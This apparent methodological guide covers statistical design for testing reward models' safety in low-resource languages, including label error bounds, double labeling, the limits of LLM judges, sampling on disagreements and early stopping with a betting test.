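Finding no wrong labels among 150 puts an upper limit of 2.0% on the label error rate. Even if the model agreed with every wrong label, its error rate on harmful requests would be at most 7.2% + 2.0% = 9.2%, which is below 10%. (Each limit has 95% confidence, so their sum has at least 90%.) If the fourth speaker had changed two labels, the sum would be 11.3%, and the operator could claim a pass only by assuming that the model doesn't make the same mistakes as the labelers.

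### Making a budget go further

Adapting English preference pairs is usually cheaper than writing new ones, and using the same items in both languages reduces the sample needed for a comparison with English. If a model is 80% accurate in both languages, showing that it is within 5 points of its English accuracy takes about 790 pairs per language with separate items. With parallel items, it takes about 495 if the model is right in only one language on 20% of them (d = 0.2).

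Translated prompts can stop testing what they were meant to test, though. One prompt in the second joint exercise concerned the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, which has expired in Canada, where the Cantonese evaluator was working. The Farsi team translated into formal language, although people may write to chatbots informally. Pairs written by native speakers are better evidence for the safety limit itself. A tester limited to 500 pairs could write 100 of them from scratch and check whether the error rate is much higher on these than on the translated ones, since 100 pairs would reveal only a large difference.

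Suppose the budget covers 1,000 judgments, and each speaker independently mislabels 5% of pairs. The tester can label 1,000 pairs once or 500 pairs twice. If the tester labels 500 pairs twice and drops those on which the two speakers disagree, about 450 pairs remain, with about 0.3% of them mislabeled.

| Design | Pairs | Measured error rate if the true rate is 6% | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
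| One label each | 1,000 | 10.4% | 1.0 points |
| Two labels each | 450 | 6.2% | 1.1 points |

Two labels are clearly better for a safety limit, but single labels are better for comparing two reward models in one language, because the 1,000 pairs are worth about 810 perfectly labeled ones. Dropping disagreements also removes ambiguous cases, which can make the test too easy, so it is safer to pay a third speaker to settle the disagreements. Real speakers will also share some mistakes. In the joint exercise, four Korean reviewers often disagreed, and a reviewer sometimes changed a verdict on a second reading.

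A language model is a poor substitute for the second speaker. In the Japanese part of the exercise, human annotators found 81 of 400 answers from one chatbot unacceptable, and the LLM judge missed 40 of them. For the other chatbot, it missed 19 of 30. It never rejected an answer that the humans accepted, so all its mistakes made the chatbots look safer. The human annotators could see the judge's verdicts, which may have influenced them, and Vij and colleagues recommend blind annotation. There is little research on when such judges can be trusted in low-resource languages. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* found 650 papers that mention LLM judges, but only 49 whose titles or abstracts also mention multilingual or low-resource work.

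**Pairs on which models disagree.** A comparison of two models depends only on the pairs where they disagree, so speakers don't have to label the rest. To detect a 3-point difference at d = 0.2, the tester runs both models on 1,740 unlabeled pairs and has speakers label only the roughly 350 where the models choose different answers. The estimated difference is unbiased if the speakers label all of these pairs or a random sample of them.

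Labeling only the pairs on which two models disagree doesn't measure safety. Two models that are each 90% accurate may disagree on 10% of pairs, and each would be right on only half of those. Speakers of the language would never review the pairs on which both models prefer the harmful answer. The tester can fix this by also labeling a random sample of the pairs on which the models agree, then weighting each group's accuracy by its share of all pairs. If the models disagree on 20% of pairs, and model A is right on 60% of those and 95% of the rest, A's accuracy is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 60% = 88%.

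In *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026) go further and select the most extreme disagreements. They had ten reward models score answers to 1,000 prompts. For each of the 45 pairs of models, they kept the ten cases where the models' preferences differed most, 450 in all, and Claude Sonnet 4 decided which answer was better. The resulting ranking differed greatly from RewardBench 2's. The models' agreement with Claude ranged from 91.6% for Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B to 24.9% for Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B.

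The selection favors cases where at least one model is badly wrong, so a score of 24.9% doesn't mean the model is worse than guessing in ordinary use. These cases aren't a random sample, so no weighting can turn the result into an error rate. The method is useful for finding weaknesses that a later test should cover. In a low-resource language, native speakers would have to replace the LLM judge.

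A model's score in one language can help predict its score in a closely related one. Among the nine MM-Eval models whose Safety scores have clear language labels, Italian and Galician scores differ by 3.8 points on average, which is within sampling error, while Italian and Basque scores differ by 14.6 points. Italian and Galician are both Romance languages, and Basque has no known relatives. A tester can use related languages to decide where to collect more pairs, but should decide whether a language passes from that language's own results, without shrinkage.

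**Stopping early.** A tester can stop as soon as the model has failed. In the 500-pair plan, a model fails at its 22nd error on harmful requests. A model with a true error rate of 20% will reach that point after about 110 of the 300 harmful-request pairs on average. Stopping there requires no statistical correction, because further pairs couldn't change the outcome.

Stopping early to declare a model safe requires a different test. The betting method that Khosravi and Huo use for ranks also works for a single error rate. To show that the rate is below 10%, the tester starts with a capital of 1 and multiplies it by 1.056 (0.95/0.90) after every correct choice and by 0.5 (0.05/0.10) after every error. The tester accepts the model if the capital reaches 20. If the true error rate is 10% or more, the tester will accept the model at most 5% of the time, however often they check the capital.

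If a model's true error rate is 5% and the test can continue indefinitely, the capital reaches 20 after about 180 pairs on average. With a maximum of 300 pairs, the model passes roughly 85% of the time, compared with 95% under the fixed plan. Stopping early is worthwhile if speakers label the pairs as the test proceeds, but saves little if all the labels already exist. The tester must put the pairs in random order beforehand. Khosravi and Huo's guarantee also doesn't hold if the tester chooses items in response to earlier results, so a tester can't combine early stopping with a search for the pairs on which models disagree most.
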